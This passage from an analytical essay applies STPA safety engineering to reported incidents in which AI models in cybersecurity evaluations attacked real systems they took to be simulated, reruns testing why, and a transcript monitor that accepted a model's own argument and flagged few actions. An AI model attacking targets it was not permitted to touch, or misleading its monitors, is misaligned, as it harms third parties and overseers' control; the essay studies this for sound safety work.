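The last two rows are less certain because they rely on what the models wrote. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently thought the targets were simulated. By September the company thought it should not have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements. A safer question, which Dulac and colleagues asked about institutions, is whether the necessary information arrived.

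Mythos 5 did receive much of the evidence that it was acting on a real system. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. The fault may therefore have been in its decision rule as well as in its process model.

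Anthropic's experiments help to distinguish a faulty process model from a faulty decision rule. Its researchers returned to points in the original runs, changed what the model could see, and let it continue. If correct information changes the action, the process model was probably at fault, and if it doesn't, the decision rule is more likely to be.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Further evidence that the company was real | Still acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
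| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted in 23%, mostly just reading data |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Backed off in every run, compared with 5.5% before |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the internet was real | Much more likely to say so, but no less likely to act |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route |

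Opus 4.7's main error seems to have been about what it was permitted to do. Mythos 5 acted as if it could attack anything that had not definitely been shown to be real. Leveson's rule for the high-voltage door is the opposite, and would have kept Mythos 5 away from anything that was not definitely part of the test.

Anthropic warns that its edited runs did not perfectly reproduce the originals. Even so, an AI may be easier to analyse than an institution in this respect, because an analyst cannot rerun an official's decision with one fact changed.

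### What STPA could have found beforehand

A competent STPA would probably have found most of the faults in the test environment. Starting a run is unsafe if nobody has checked that the environment is sealed. The order to stop a run will come too late if nobody is watching. Shutting down a target machine is unsafe while the model is still working on it, as happened to the research model after 24 hours. The broken exit command is a loss scenario in which a correct command has no effect.

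An ordinary security review might also have found the open connection. The early shutdown and the broken exit are easier to overlook, but STPA's questions about timing and ineffective commands lead directly to them. They also mattered, since the research model quit within four turns every time Anthropic gave it a working way to quit at the point where its target disappeared.

These faults largely correspond to the measures in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task is possible, state which targets are allowed, and monitor the run as it happens. It also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if a misconfigured environment gives the model access and makes the second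 sentence false.

Someone watching the runs would have had time to intervene, so speed was not the main problem. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published its package. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs, and it did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August.

Other important facts came only from studying the models. An analyst could have noted that a model might ignore evidence that a system was real, but that would have been one scenario among hundreds. Anthropic had to run experiments to find out how quickly an instruction lost its effect. A reminder to attack only permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In STPA terms, the command stops working too soon, and a company has to measure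 this to know how often to repeat the command.

The monitoring had a similar weakness. One of Anthropic's monitors used another Claude model to review transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written argument that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Mythos 5 was supplying part of the feedback about itself, so it could mislead the monitor without trying to. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task, so the incidents are little evidence of how well STPA would work with a scheming model.

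Anthropic's staff also had a wrong process model of Mythos 5 when they chose which version to release. They had trained one version with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

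In a later simulation, the released version took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while seven other Claude models ranged from 12% to 39%. The simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. Anthropic had no warning from earlier alignment tests, because none combined a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real. STPA could have suggested testing that combination, but someone would still have had to run the test to see how the model behaved.

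### The system and the model inside it

Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, names autonomy and software as sources of new kinds of loss, but her remedy is still to constrain the whole system. Jeffrey Snover follows the same reasoning when he points out that AI is only one component, as reported by the Berkman Klein Center. A webcast from the Carnegie Mellon institute that ran the drone exercise (SEI, 2026) also presents STPA optimistically, as a way to build stronger assurance for systems that include AI.

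Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environment had been sealed, which gives some support to focusing on the system around the model. But the company also says its models should behave well when other safeguards fail. STAMP supports this expectation because a model that holds credentials and chooses targets is a controller, so the system's safety depends partly on the model's decision rule. Treating AI as one component of a system is therefore no reason to pay less attention to its behaviour.

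A deeper objection from critics of borrowing from older safety fields is that nobody understands a large neural network well enough. When a failure could be catastrophic, engineers expect to understand the internal design of the critical parts as well as test them. A control structure can put barriers around the network, but it does not provide that understanding.

Mylius cites a 2025 argument by Ryan Greenblatt that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, because achieving enough security and ruling out scheming are so hard. Mylius replies that STPA would still give a company better information about its risks than an unstructured discussion. That is a reasonable defence of using the method, but a much weaker claim than saying the system is safe.

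Some older methods transfer to AI better than others. Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical risk models for loss of control because there is no agreed way to break the problem into steps, no history of catastrophic cases, and no mature test of how likely an AI model is to misbehave. They recommend using STPA alongside tests of the AI model itself.
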